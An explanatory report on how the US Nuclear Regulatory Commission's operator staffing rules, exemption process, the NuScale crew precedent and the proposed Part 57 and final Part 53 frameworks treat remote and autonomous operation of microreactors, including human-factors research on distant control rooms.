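# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and remote or autonomous operation of advanced reactors

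## What do US rules require of reactor operators, and how can a plant be excused?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and the people who run them. Strictly, "the Commission" means the commissioners who head the agency, adopt its rules and decide policy. The staff review applications, inspect plants and write guidance. When a new technology raises a question that existing policy doesn't answer, the staff send the commissioners a policy paper, called a SECY paper, to inform them or ask for a decision.

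Several of these papers since 2020 have dealt with microreactors, which have about one percent or less of the power of a large plant. Many would be built in a factory. According to the NRC's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Factory-Fabricated Micro-Reactors*, an enclosure to a 2024 policy paper, developers have suggested that a self-contained unit might be ready to run within days to weeks of the start of site work. Developers also want to run such plants with few operators, with operators in a distant control room, or without operator action. The rules these plants have to meet were developed around large water-cooled plants with a crew on site.

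Four arrangements are easy to confuse in discussions of these plans. In remote monitoring, a person outside the site boundary watches plant data but sends no commands. In remote operation, people control the reactor from outside the boundary. According to the NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), operators in one place might run several plants this way. Automation is a device or system that carries out a task, such as a circuit that shuts the reactor down when a reading passes a limit. Autonomous operation means the plant can run and fulfil its safety functions without a human operator, even when communications fail, and can compensate for faults without outside help.

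Automation is one way to make a plant autonomous, but a highly automated plant can still have a full crew. An autonomous plant may also have people on site. In a 2021 white paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors*, NRC staff noted that an autonomous design might still need people for some manual operations, for monitoring and for periodic maintenance.

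### The operator rules

Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the legal basis for operator licensing, directs the Commission to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, determine their qualifications, issue their licences and suspend those licences for violations. It does not set a minimum crew size or require operators to work in a particular place. According to the NRC white paper, the staff concluded in 2020 that the agency could license a plant without licensed operators even if Congress did not amend the Act. Until the agency wrote a rule for such plants, however, each one would need exemptions from existing regulations.

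Those regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), available online as the eCFR. Section 50.54 lists conditions that apply to every power reactor operating licence under Part 50, the older licensing route. Most of them also apply to combined licences under Part 52, which cover both construction and operation. For combined licences, the operator conditions take effect once the Commission finds that the finished plant meets its acceptance criteria.

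Paragraph (i) of section 50.54 forbids the plant's licensee to let anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with exceptions set out elsewhere. Paragraph (k) of the same section requires an operator or senior operator to be at the controls whenever the facility is operating. Section 55.3, in the NRC's *License requirements*, requires individuals to hold a Commission licence to work as an operator or senior operator.

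Paragraph (m) sets a minimum on-site crew for each shift and specifies where operators must be. A senior operator responsible for the whole plant must be on site whenever any unit contains fuel. Whenever a unit is running, a senior operator must be in the control room, in addition to a separate operator or senior operator at the controls of each fuelled unit. During refuelling and other changes to the core, a senior operator must supervise directly and have no other duties.

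The minimum crew depends on how many units a site has, how many are running and how many control rooms they share. With every unit running, the figures per shift are:

| Plant | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two units, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two units, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three units, two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three units, three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 10 |

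A single unit that is shut down still needs one of each. Sharing a control room reduces the required staff by two at a two-unit site, but the table covers at most three units and has no entry for more than two units sharing a control room.

Remote operation conflicts most clearly with paragraph (m), because the crew numbers are for people on site. The conflict with paragraph (k) is less clear. That paragraph requires an operator to be present at the controls but does not specify where the controls must be, so a developer could argue that an operator in a distant control room satisfies it. A plant with no operator would need relief from both paragraphs. Remote monitoring needs no relief if the licensed crew stays at its post.

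The crew table is newer than the other requirements. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) traces it to a July 1983 rule that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the regulations required only an operator at the controls and a senior operator at the facility or readily available on call. The guidance acknowledges that staffing numbers based on large water-cooled reactors could be too high or too low for a different design.

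### What the minimum costs a small plant

Developers object to the number of licensed people a plant needs. A one-unit plant, for example, must have at least four per shift. It has to fill those posts around the clock and allow for training, leave and illness. The NRC staff's long-standing review criterion, repeated in the agency's 2026 guidance, is enough licensed people for five shift rotations, which comes to 20 people.

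A licensed crew of 20 is one person for every 50 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt plant. At a 5-megawatt microreactor under the same rule, it is four people per megawatt, or 200 times the ratio at the large plant. Suppose each person costs the employer $200,000 a year, a round figure assumed for illustration, and both plants produce 90 percent of their maximum output over the year. The crew then adds about 50 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at the large plant and about $100 at the microreactor.

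Remote operation would let reactors share operators. Ten 5-megawatt reactors on separate sites would need 200 licensed people. If a single crew of four could run all ten from one room, the same five-crew rota would need 20 people, or one for every 2.5 megawatts. That would still be 20 times the large plant's staffing per megawatt, which helps to explain why some developers want no licensed operators at all.

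### The exemption test

A company that wants a smaller crew under Part 50 or Part 52 can ask for an exemption. The legal test, in 10 CFR 50.12, has two parts. First, the exemption must be authorised by law, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. The NRC (2020) instructs its reactor-licensing staff to consider an exemption no further if it fails any of these conditions.

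Second, at least one of six "special circumstances" must be present:

- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would bring undue hardship, or costs well above those the agency contemplated when it adopted the rule or those that similar licensees bear.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
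- The relief is temporary and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
- Some other material circumstance exists that the agency did not consider when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

The second circumstance seems to fit a microreactor most naturally. The crew table is meant to ensure that a plant has enough qualified people to run it and respond to emergencies, and a developer can try to show that fewer people can do this. The cost comparison above is relevant to the third circumstance. If an applicant relies on the sixth alone, the agency's executive director must consult the Commission before the exemption can be granted.

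Cost alone cannot justify an exemption, because the applicant must still meet the first part of the test. Passing both parts does not guarantee an exemption, since the Commission "may" grant one, and the staff also conduct a technical evaluation and an environmental review. They look for earlier exemptions from the same requirement, but according to the NRC instruction, a precedent does not relax the test, and special circumstances may be unique to each application.

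### How the staff judge a smaller crew

The technical evaluation of a crew-size exemption follows the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005), which is not legally binding. Under this guidance, the proposed crew must keep the public about as safe as compliance with the existing rule would. The review has 11 steps.

In step 1, the staff review the scope of the request, including any familiar terms, such as "control room" or "operator", that the applicant wants to use in a new sense. In step 2, they examine the concept of operations, meaning how the organisation, staffing and management fit the plant's design. In step 3, they check whether the applicant has identified the operating conditions that would most challenge the smaller crew, because coping in easy conditions is weak evidence that the crew is adequate.

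In steps 4 to 8, the applicant carries out its own analyses, each of which feeds the next. It reviews operating experience from similar plants or from other industries with similar operations. It lists the functions that keep the plant safe and assigns each to people or to machines, using human strengths and avoiding human limitations. It breaks those functions down into tasks and looks for problems with timing, workload, competing demands and situation awareness (the operators' understanding of the plant's state). It then defines jobs based on the tasks and uses them to develop a staffing plan, which specifies how many people are needed and with which qualifications.

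In step 9, the reviewers may ask for more information, such as a human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make particular errors. Step 10 is validation, which the guidance calls "the most important step". The applicant has to test the staffing plan against measured performance so that the reviewers can see how crew, plant and automation interact as events unfold. Step 11 is the decision, which is based on the findings as a whole.

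The staff anticipated remote operation when they wrote this method. The NRC's 2005 guidance says the agency might receive requests to control several sites from one room and to widen the meaning of "at the controls" to cover portable devices used off site. It also lists concerns for reviewers, including whether operators can keep track of several units at once and whether people in different places can coordinate their control of a plant, but it sets no numerical limit for either.

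### The NuScale precedent

By March 2021 the staff had applied NUREG-1791 only twice, according to the NRC white paper. The best-documented case is NuScale Power, a US company whose design put up to 12 small reactor modules under one control room. The crew table had no entry for that arrangement, and the requirement for a person at the controls of each fuelled unit could have meant 12 operators. In 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six. It tested three senior operators and three operators in a simulator under heavy workload, and the staff accepted the crew size during their review of the design.

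NuScale then halved the crew. It described its revised plan as having two senior operators and one operator for up to 12 modules, with an additional senior operator on the plant floor during refuelling. The plan also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC began requiring on shift after Three Mile Island to help the crew diagnose accidents. In a paper to the commissioners, the NRC staff reported that NuScale justified this by citing improved control room displays, less reliance on operator action, and better-qualified shift managers and senior operators.

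According to the staff's safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with the plan, crews of three worked through three new scenarios in a simulator of the 12-module control room. One simulated core damage. Another combined a serious event on one module with further events on a second. The third affected every module, so the crew had to perform a long series of manual shutdowns. Participants had 30 hours of simulator training beforehand, which included only 3 of the test's 20 events. NRC staff watched recordings of each trial.

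The crews completed every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. In one trial, they left an administrative task with no deadline unfinished because a disturbance on another unit needed their attention, which the staff considered reasonable. Workload rose at some points, as planned. The staff reasoned that a crew able to handle events this severe could also handle the milder ones that the plant is designed to withstand.

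NuScale's plan lets one of the three operators be elsewhere on the site, but all three were in the simulated control room from the start of every scenario. When the NRC staff pressed NuScale on this weakness, the company replied that the design leaves ample time to respond. The staff accepted this because two people would always be in the control room and one person could perform the few actions that matter.

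The acceptance therefore depends on the reactor as much as on the crew. It holds only if the accident analysis does not rely on operator action for design-basis events. For rarer accidents, the design can require only a few important human actions (NuScale's had two), all easy to recognise and possible for one operator to perform in the control room. A design that does not meet these conditions needs a new evaluation. The staff raised this point because NuScale was already planning to increase each module's output from 50 to 60 megawatts.

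The approval sets a narrow precedent. Three scenarios in a developer's simulator are good evidence about that crew and that design, but they did not test remote operation, since the whole crew was on site. A future plant can cite the approved plan, and the NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists it for a later version of the reactor. However, a plant that uses the plan must still request an exemption from the staffing rule that applies to it.

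The method also does not extend easily to a plant with no operators. In the 2021 white paper, the NRC staff pointed out that NUREG-1791 does not address a licensed crew of zero. The method relies mainly on evidence from watching operators work in a simulator, and a developer whose safety case relies on no operator action may have little reason to pay for such tests. Without them, the staff may lack the data to make a decision. In the same paper, the staff called for another way to make the safety case, with analysis in proportion to the plant's risk.

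### Guidance for remote and autonomous proposals

In July 2025 the NRC staff set out a timetable for filling that gap, in tables marked as not being official agency positions. The staff planned near-term guidance for that summer. It would adapt a screening method from Part 53, a new licensing framework that was then still proposed, for remote and autonomous proposals under Parts 50 and 52, including exemption requests. The method identifies "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which meet their safety criteria without human action to mitigate events. Long-term guidance covering Parts 50, 52 and 53 was to follow by summer 2027, after further research. The staff gave both sets of guidance medium priority and marked them as dependent on cybersecurity work.

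The NRC staff adapted NUREG-1791 to Part 53 in separate staffing guidance from March 2026. Under Part 53, an applicant proposes its own minimum crew and defends it by analysis, so it needs no exemption from the crew table. The applicant must describe any plan to control several sites from one room and any off-site monitoring with portable devices. The guidance covers only plants whose operators hold individual licences, and it does not apply to applications under Parts 50 and 52. For those applications, the crew table was still in paragraph (m) after the NRC amended Part 50 in April 2026.

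## When would the new rules let a reactor run with no operator on site?

Part 57, a licensing framework the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026, would let a reactor run with nobody on site if the agency approved a staffing plan that placed the operators elsewhere. The plant would still need licensed people who could shut it down immediately. Their licences would be much easier to obtain if the plant could stay within a set radiation dose limit in an accident without any operator action. Part 53, a broader framework the NRC finalised in March 2026, makes a similar distinction between plants that rely on people in an accident and plants that don't.

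### What the commissioners have voted on

The NRC's web page *Proposed Part 57* lists three policy papers that led up to the rule. SECY-20-0093, from October 2020, covered policy and licensing questions about microreactors in general. The page lists no Commission decision on this paper.

In SECY-24-0008, a February 2024 paper on fuelling and testing reactors at a factory, the staff recommended that a fuelled reactor should not count as "in operation" until someone removes the features that prevent a chain reaction. The Commission approved this position on 17 June 2025, according to *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), from the attorneys general of New Mexico, California and other states. The operator rules are conditions of an operating licence, so the decision affects when they begin to apply to a factory-built reactor, but it doesn't settle where the operators may be.

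The third paper, SECY-25-0052, from July 2025, covered licensing further copies of a design that the NRC has already approved, including strategies for standardising both the reactor and the programmes for operating it. A standard programme might save a developer from defending the same arrangements again at every site. The Commission issued its decision on the paper on 13 November 2025. None of the decisions on the NRC's list is specifically about remote operation.

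### Part 53

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to write Part 53. The agency finished more than a year before the end-of-2027 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Developers can apply under Part 53 or still use Parts 50 and 52, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

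Part 53 distinguishes self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which need no human action to mitigate events, from interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities, which do. Operators at interaction-dependent facilities need individual licences. Self-reliant facilities can use generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), who are covered as a class by a single licence and don't have to apply to the NRC individually.

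One criterion for a self-reliant plant concerns defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. If the NRC required an alert operator as one of those layers, few plants could qualify. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the US industry's trade association, called the final wording on operator actions an improvement because it is flexible. It also complained that the NRC hadn't clarified defence in depth more generally, and that the rule barely reduces the training records a plant must keep for its GLROs.

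The March 2026 staffing guidance for Part 53, DRO-ISG-2023-02, doesn't cover plants run by generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs). Those plants have the strongest case for having nobody on site.

### Why the NRC proposed another framework

Part 53 can accommodate microreactors, but the NRC also designed it for large, complex plants. Two instructions pushed the agency towards simpler rules. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to put strategies for licensing microreactors into its regulatory framework by July 2027. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the agency to set up a process for licensing microreactors and modular reactors in large numbers.

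The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which contains the proposed rule, assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. The agency expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, if construction and any hearing go smoothly. It estimates that the rule would save the agency and the industry about $3.76 billion, at a 7 percent discount rate, because applicants would need fewer exemptions.

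The executive order set deadlines of 23 February 2026 for the Part 57 proposal, which came out about two months late, and 23 November 2026 for the final rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reported that the NRC had just finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a different rule about using test data from government reactor projects. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal less than four weeks before its deadline, and no final text had been found by early December.

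### The dose test in Part 57

A design must meet two conditions to use Part 57. Under proposed section 57.25(a), an accident must not give anyone outside the area the licensee controls a dose of more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). The plant also may not hold more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined.

The NRC would then use the same 1 rem figure to decide what kind of operators the plant needs. If the design keeps the dose within the limit without operator action, the plant is an operator-independent facility and can use GLROs. If someone has to act to meet the limit, it is an operator-dependent facility, which can still use Part 57 but needs individually licensed operators.

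Suppose a plant's worst analysed accident would give a dose of 0.4 rem if an operator opened a valve and 3 rem if nobody did. The plant is operator-dependent because it meets the dose limit only with the operator's help. If the dose without help were 0.8 rem, the plant would be operator-independent, even if opening the valve would reduce the dose further.

The classification affects how much the NRC checks each person who runs the plant:

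| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, after an application to the NRC | General, with no application |
| Initial examination | The NRC approves the methods, decides on each licence and may run the examination itself | The NRC approves the methods, and the plant's licensee runs the examination |
| Training programme | The NRC approves and inspects it | The NRC inspects it but doesn't approve it in advance |
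| Medical requirement | Examination by a physician and certification | None |

The NRC justifies its lighter treatment of generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) by saying they aren't expected to perform safety functions. Their employer can excuse them from some or all of the initial examination because of earlier training and experience, if its approved programme allows. The employer must report their names to the NRC every year. The NRC could still suspend individual GLROs or bar them from working under the general licence.

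Neither class of plant would have to train its operators on a full replica of the control room. An employer could use a simulator that reproduces only part of the plant, or the plant itself, if it showed that this met the other requirements.

### What would remain of the operator's job

Part 57 has no fixed minimum crew like the one in section 50.54(m). Instead, each applicant would propose a staffing plan and support it with human-factors analysis, which examines whether people can do the work reliably with the equipment and information they have. Once the NRC approved the plan, following it would be a condition of the plant's licence. The company would then need a licence amendment to move its operators off site or give them more reactors to run, if doing so changed the plan.

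The notice also covers sites where nobody works. Some microreactors would use uranium that is more highly enriched than ordinary power-plant fuel. If nobody were on site, the licensee would have to take a physical inventory of this fuel at least every six months, instead of every 12, as added assurance that none had gone missing.

Only licensed people could operate the controls, with specified exceptions for trainees and others. The NRC interprets the Atomic Energy Act as requiring this. An unlicensed "auxiliary operator" could work other equipment, but a licensed person would have to monitor plant conditions during any work that could affect the reactor's power.

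Even at an operator-independent plant, the licensed staff would need enough information to judge the plant's condition in an emergency, and they would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately. That information would include the state of the safety systems, possible core damage and any radioactive leakage.

A GLRO could also authorise a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if public safety required it. The NRC accepts that this fits awkwardly with a plant whose safety doesn't depend on operators, but reasons that nobody can predict every situation, so someone qualified should be free to respond to one the rules don't cover.

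Part 57 would allow automatic load following, which section 50.54 doesn't permit. The reactor would raise or lower its output in response to an outside signal, such as one reflecting demand for electricity, without an operator's decision. The licensee would need safeguards to keep demand for power from compromising safety. These could be automatic controls, automatic protective features or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in.

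### What happens if the link fails?

A hypothetical 5-megawatt microreactor has nobody on site. Its operators work 300 miles away, and the nearest technician is three hours away by road. A storm cuts every communications link, and then the main cooling system stops.

In the first version of the plant, a temperature sensor triggers an automatic shutdown, and the remaining heat escapes through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air. The developer has calculated that the worst accident would give a dose of 0.2 rem if no one intervened. The plant is operator-independent, and losing the link doesn't change the dose.

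The outage takes away the operators' information and their ability to shut the reactor down by hand, so the developer would have to explain to the NRC how the plant meets the requirements for both when the link is down. The developer might install a second link that uses different equipment, or keep a licensed person close to the plant. It could also make the reactor shut itself down whenever contact is lost. This would be the simplest option for safety, but an ordinary network fault could then cut off the customer's power.

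In the second version, someone has to open a backup cooling valve within two hours. The dose is 0.4 rem if the valve opens and 3 rem if it doesn't. The plant met the entry test only because the developer's analysis assumed that an operator would open the valve. With the link down, the operators can't send the command, and the technician arrives an hour too late, so the dose could reach three times the limit.

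The developer could fix this by stationing someone at the plant, showing that the link is reliable enough to count on in an accident, or redesigning the valve to open by itself. If the new valve kept the dose below 1 rem without human action, the plant would become operator-independent and could use GLROs. Developers who want remote operation therefore have a strong incentive to automate any action their safety analysis relies on.

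An operator might also make an accident worse. Suppose that, just before the storm, an operator at the first plant mistakenly sent a command that blocked its natural cooling. The two classes in Part 57 depend on what operators *need* to do to keep the dose below 1 rem. The rules address possible mistakes separately. For example, a company could design its own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as drug testing and fatigue, only if the plant needed no operator action and no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose over the limit. The NRC asked commenters how to determine whether an error could do that.

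### Objections to the proposal

The NRC expects remote and autonomous operation to be a "paradigm shift" for the industry and for itself. The proposed rules would allow both, but the agency asked the public whether it should allow them for plants whose accidents would have low consequences. It also asked what further requirements and guidance its reviewers would need.

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia object to the 1 rem figure, noting that it is ten times the NRC's annual dose limit for members of the public and that the Environmental Protection Agency uses 1 rem as the projected dose at which evacuation or sheltering should begin. They quote the NRC's answer that the figure is a design benchmark, not an acceptable public exposure. That is a fair reply to the first comparison, because the annual limit applies to licensed operations and the 1 rem criterion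 applies to accidents. The states accept that the two numbers needn't match, but they want the NRC to explain why 1 rem is the right threshold for a faster licensing route.

Their better argument is about the source of the number, which the NRC took from its rules for research reactors. Those are mostly small machines with decades of operating history. The attorneys general say that a Part 57 plant could hold 800 to 1,000 times as much uranium as a typical university reactor. The licence limits they cite, 12 to 25 kilograms, imply a ratio of about 400 to 830, which is still very large. With more fuel, much more depends on the developer's calculation being right, although the dose wouldn't necessarily be higher, since every plant would have to show that it stays below 1 rem.

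Part 57 would let developers choose between two methods for that calculation. One assumes the worst failures and the largest release, however unlikely. The other considers only accidents that are credible for the design. The NRC acknowledges that this choice could give two identical reactors different site boundaries and safety classifications. It could also affect staffing. If a developer excludes the only accident in which an operator has to act, the plant would be classified as operator-independent, and its operators would no longer need individual licences or medical examinations. A reviewer of a plan for an unstaffed site would need to look closely at which accidents the developer left out.

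The states also accuse the NRC of letting industry choose its own operator qualifications. This is only partly true, because the agency would approve the staffing plan and the examination methods for both classes of plant. The criticism applies more to GLRO training, which the NRC would inspect but not approve in advance. Operating experience is also limited. The attorneys general found no commercial microreactor operating in the United States in June 2026. The most advanced private demonstration, by Antares Nuclear, had sustained a chain reaction that month but produced no electricity.

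Industry groups have pushed to make more plants eligible. In August 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to change the rule's working title, which referred to "Other Low Consequence Reactors", because the title implied too narrow a scope. The proposed rule instead refers to reactors with "comparable risk profiles", a phrase the states criticise because the NRC hasn't defined it. At public meetings in July 2025, several participants asked the agency to drop the 10-ton fuel limit and rely on the dose test alone, but the states want to keep both.

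Eligibility could also depend on how the rules treat sites with several reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objects that section 57.25 seems to require developers to consider accidents at several units even when the units are independent. Older siting rules require this only when the units are so connected that an accident in one could affect the safe operation of another. For example, if ten reactors on one site could each cause a dose of 0.2 rem, each would pass on its own, but their combined dose would be 2 rem.

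Remote operation makes it harder to establish that reactors are independent, because ten reactors with separate cooling systems might still share a control room and a communications link. Losing that link could prevent operators from keeping all ten within the limit, though it shouldn't cause a release if none of the reactors needs an operator.

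## What problems arise when people supervise a reactor from a distance?

Someone supervising a reactor from a distant, shared control room can't hear or feel the plant, may be watching several other reactors at once, and may have to hand control to a local crew over a link that can fail. Researchers can explain how each of these conditions might lead to mistakes, but they know much less about how often mistakes would happen, because remote operation is new to the nuclear industry.

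### Four control-room arrangements

The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began consulting industry on remote operation in early 2024. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements. These are research examples, and the NRC has endorsed none of them.

| Concept | Who normally controls the reactor | Control room on site | Remote operation? |
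|---|---|---|---|
| A | A crew on site | Yes | No |
| B | A crew on site, while others watch plant data from elsewhere | Yes | No |
| C | A crew off site | Yes, fully equipped, with people available to take over | Yes |
| D | A crew off site | No, though there may be a small shutdown panel | Yes |

Operators in a conventional plant already control pumps and valves at some distance from the control room, so the definition of remote operation is based on the site boundary. Under Concepts C and D, one crew could run reactors on several sites. A real plant might fall between the two, for example with only some of its controls on site.

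Concept B is partly familiar. *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) describes the Emergency Response Data System, which sends live data from US plants to the NRC's operations centre without giving the agency any control.

Monitoring becomes harder to distinguish from operating when people off site influence decisions. An off-site engineer who notices an odd reading might recommend that the local crew test a valve. A supervisor in the same office might order the crew to raise power. In both cases only the crew moves the controls, but the supervisor has arguably taken command of the reactor. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that the boundary may depend on who makes the decisions as well as who moves the controls.

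### Seeing the plant through a screen

To maintain situation awareness, operators have to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. When a pump bearing starts to wear out, someone on site might hear the grinding, but a remote operator will learn of it only if the designer fitted a suitable sensor, the link carries the reading and the display makes the change noticeable. If the reading is ambiguous, there may be nobody nearby to inspect the pump, especially under Concept D.

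Designers can add cameras and sensors to replace some of what operators lose by being away from the reactor. Hughes Green and colleagues think the resulting awareness may be different but not necessarily worse. For instance, operators might rely more on training and their mental picture of how the plant behaves to predict what it will do.

In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC researchers Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators of advanced reactors to work through digital displays and perform few manual actions in routine operation. An operator on site would therefore also lose some of the cues that a remote operator lacks, but could still walk over to the equipment.

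Automation also makes the work uneven. Operators may have little to do for long periods and then suddenly face many demanding decisions. They have to catch up with events while using skills they rarely practise. They may also miss the automation's mistakes because they trust it too much, or intervene when they shouldn't because they trust it too little. Morrow and Hughes Green see this swing in workload in today's plants and expect it to be larger in advanced reactors.

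### Watching several reactors at once

One operator might be able to supervise several reactors as long as they don't need attention at the same time. Suppose each reactor needs the operator's full attention 2 percent of the time, or about 175 hours a year, and that these periods are independent. With ten reactors, two or more would need attention at once for about 140 hours a year. With 20 reactors, they would do so for about 525 hours, so doubling the fleet would nearly quadruple the overlap. The real overlap could be larger, because a regional storm or a fault in shared software could disturb many reactors at once.

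Hughes Green and colleagues conclude that people in other industries faced significant challenges when they were responsible for several locations at once, and that reactor operators might too. They cite a 2012 study by Moehlenbrink, Papenfuß and Jakobi of workload in a remote tower centre, where air traffic controllers direct aircraft at airports some distance away. For experience from shipping, they cite a 2023 paper on small reactors by Blackett and colleagues at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology.

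Hughes Green and colleagues give no error rates or workload scores from either work, and they propose no limit on the number of sites. Their review is a good reason to test a proposed crew under heavy workload, but an NRC reviewer couldn't use it to decide whether one operator should supervise two reactors or ten.

An operator who supervises several reactors can also act on the wrong one. If ten plants have identical displays, someone who notices a high temperature at one plant could send the correction to another. Giving every plant its own colours and terms would make them easier to tell apart, but operators moving between them could then misread a display. Designers need to make each plant easy to identify while keeping the meaning of symbols the same across plants. The same alarm may also call for different responses at different sites, for example because emergency workers take longer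 to reach some of them.

### Handovers and lost contact

Under Concept C, a local crew with a full set of controls can take over from the remote crew. Both crews must always know which of them is in control. If each thinks the other has control, nobody acts, and if both think they have it, they may send conflicting commands. The crew taking over also needs an accurate picture of the plant, and small differences between the displays in the two control rooms could mislead it.

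Experience from shipping suggests that these handovers could come at a bad time. Hughes Green and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Skraaning, Jamieson and Guanoluisa for the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme. The review found that remote piloting was typical in open water, where conditions changed slowly and predictably, but that highly skilled local teams did most of the work near shore, where traffic was heavy. If a reactor followed the same pattern, the local crew would take over in the middle of a problem it might not have been following.

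A communications link can also fail partially. If a display freezes, the plant may appear steady when it isn't. If data arrive late, an operator may repeat a command that has already worked. Morrow and Hughes Green therefore want communications that can support operators during normal operation, cyber disruptions and poor connections.

Under Concept D, the remote crew might have to tell someone on site how to use the shutdown panel. If the voice and data links both fail, that person needs to know when to act without instructions.

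### Do lessons from other industries apply?

Morrow and Hughes Green say that many lessons from aviation, shipping, offshore energy and space flight are highly applicable to reactors. Designers in all these fields have had to test their automation thoroughly, make its goals clear to operators, and decide who has authority over it.

People supervising reactors would probably make the same kinds of mistakes as people in other fields, such as air traffic control, because those mistakes come from limits on attention and memory. Figures for how much one person can handle apply much less well to reactors. An air traffic controller may have only minutes to keep two aircraft apart, while a microreactor might give its operator hours, so a person who could manage only two airports might be able to manage more than two reactors. However, a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and an accident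 could release radioactive material.

Offshore oil and gas may offer a closer comparison. Staff at some onshore centres already shut down offshore equipment, adjust its settings and acknowledge its alarms. But even a close comparison wouldn't replace experience with reactors. The nuclear industry developed its programmes for training, procedures and fatigue over decades, and Hughes Green and colleagues warn that remote crews may not have equally mature ones.

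### The 2021 ground rules and the 2024 workshop

The NRC's 2021 paper *Ground Rules for Regulatory Feasibility of Remote Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* set out 11 findings, which are not regulations despite the title. According to Culler and colleagues' summary, developers should plan for remote operation from the start of design, treat secure data and voice links as a central concern, and address public fears by explaining the risks and precautions accurately. The NRC should expect to change some regulations, and its guidance should set performance criteria that any technology could meet. The reactor site and the remote control room would both need physical security and inspections of their physical and cyber defences.

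The findings on operators start from a "minimal risk condition", a safe state (usually a stable shutdown) that the plant should reach after something goes wrong. The remote operator's duties would depend on how much automation could do to reach that state and how soon a person would have to help. Operators would still need licences, but probably less training and oversight than now.

One finding is that quick emergency response unavoidably requires a local crew, either on site or nearby. This is difficult to reconcile with the unstaffed sites that Part 57 would allow. A developer could meet the requirement by basing a crew near an unstaffed site, but that would reduce the savings at an isolated mine or village.

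The NRC held a workshop on these questions on 31 January and 1 February 2024 to learn what developers were planning and whether its guidance for reviewing human factors would suit those plans. The draft agenda in the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Stakeholder Public Meeting* (2024) listed speakers from Westinghouse, Radiant, Kairos, GE Vernova, Flibe Energy and the utility NextEra. According to Hughes Green and colleagues, a key lesson was that developers' plans varied widely, from no remote operation to having people monitor nearly autonomous reactors from a distance.

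### Matching the review to the operator's role

With plans this different, a uniform review would be too demanding for some plants and might miss the main risks at others. For Part 53 applications, the staff have guidance called DRO-ISG-2023-03, which lets them adjust the review to each plant. The October 2024 draft, the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), has five steps:

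1. Describe how the plant will work, including what people and automation will each do in normal operation and emergencies.
2. Identify the parts of the design and operation that may warrant review, because they matter for safety or are likely to be difficult for people.
3. Choose which of the applicant's human-factors activities to examine, such as its analysis of operators' tasks or its simulator tests.
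4. Select the standards for judging them.
5. Combine these choices into a review plan, with methods, resources and a schedule.

In the earlier example, someone has to open a backup cooling valve within two hours. Reviewers would probably focus on whether a remote operator could notice the problem, select the right plant and send the command in time. If the developer made the valve open by itself, reviewers could focus instead on the analysis showing that nobody has to act.

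Hughes Green and colleagues expect this method to suffice for remote operation because it isn't limited to people inside the site boundary. Part 53 also requires good human-factors design wherever people perform or support safety and emergency functions, which would include a distant control room.

### Five classes of remote operation

In a separate Idaho study, *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025) sorted remote operation by how much people off site could control. They then assessed whether a company could practically meet the security rules for each class. Their lowest class is remote monitoring, which the NRC's researchers don't consider remote operation.

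| Class | What people off site can do | Practical under US security rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch plant data | Yes, already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from a pre-approved list | Possibly |
| 3 | Control equipment that isn't important to safety | Possibly |
| 4 | Control equipment that is significant to safety | Difficult, and likely infeasible |
| 5 | Control safety-related equipment, which the plant relies on in the accidents it must withstand | Difficult, and likely infeasible |

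The reasoning is that a remote control room needs stronger protection the more it can affect safety equipment. In the highest classes, a company would have to secure the control room and its connection to the plant much as it secures the reactor itself. If the plant accepts only commands on a pre-approved list, a mistake or an intrusion can do less harm.

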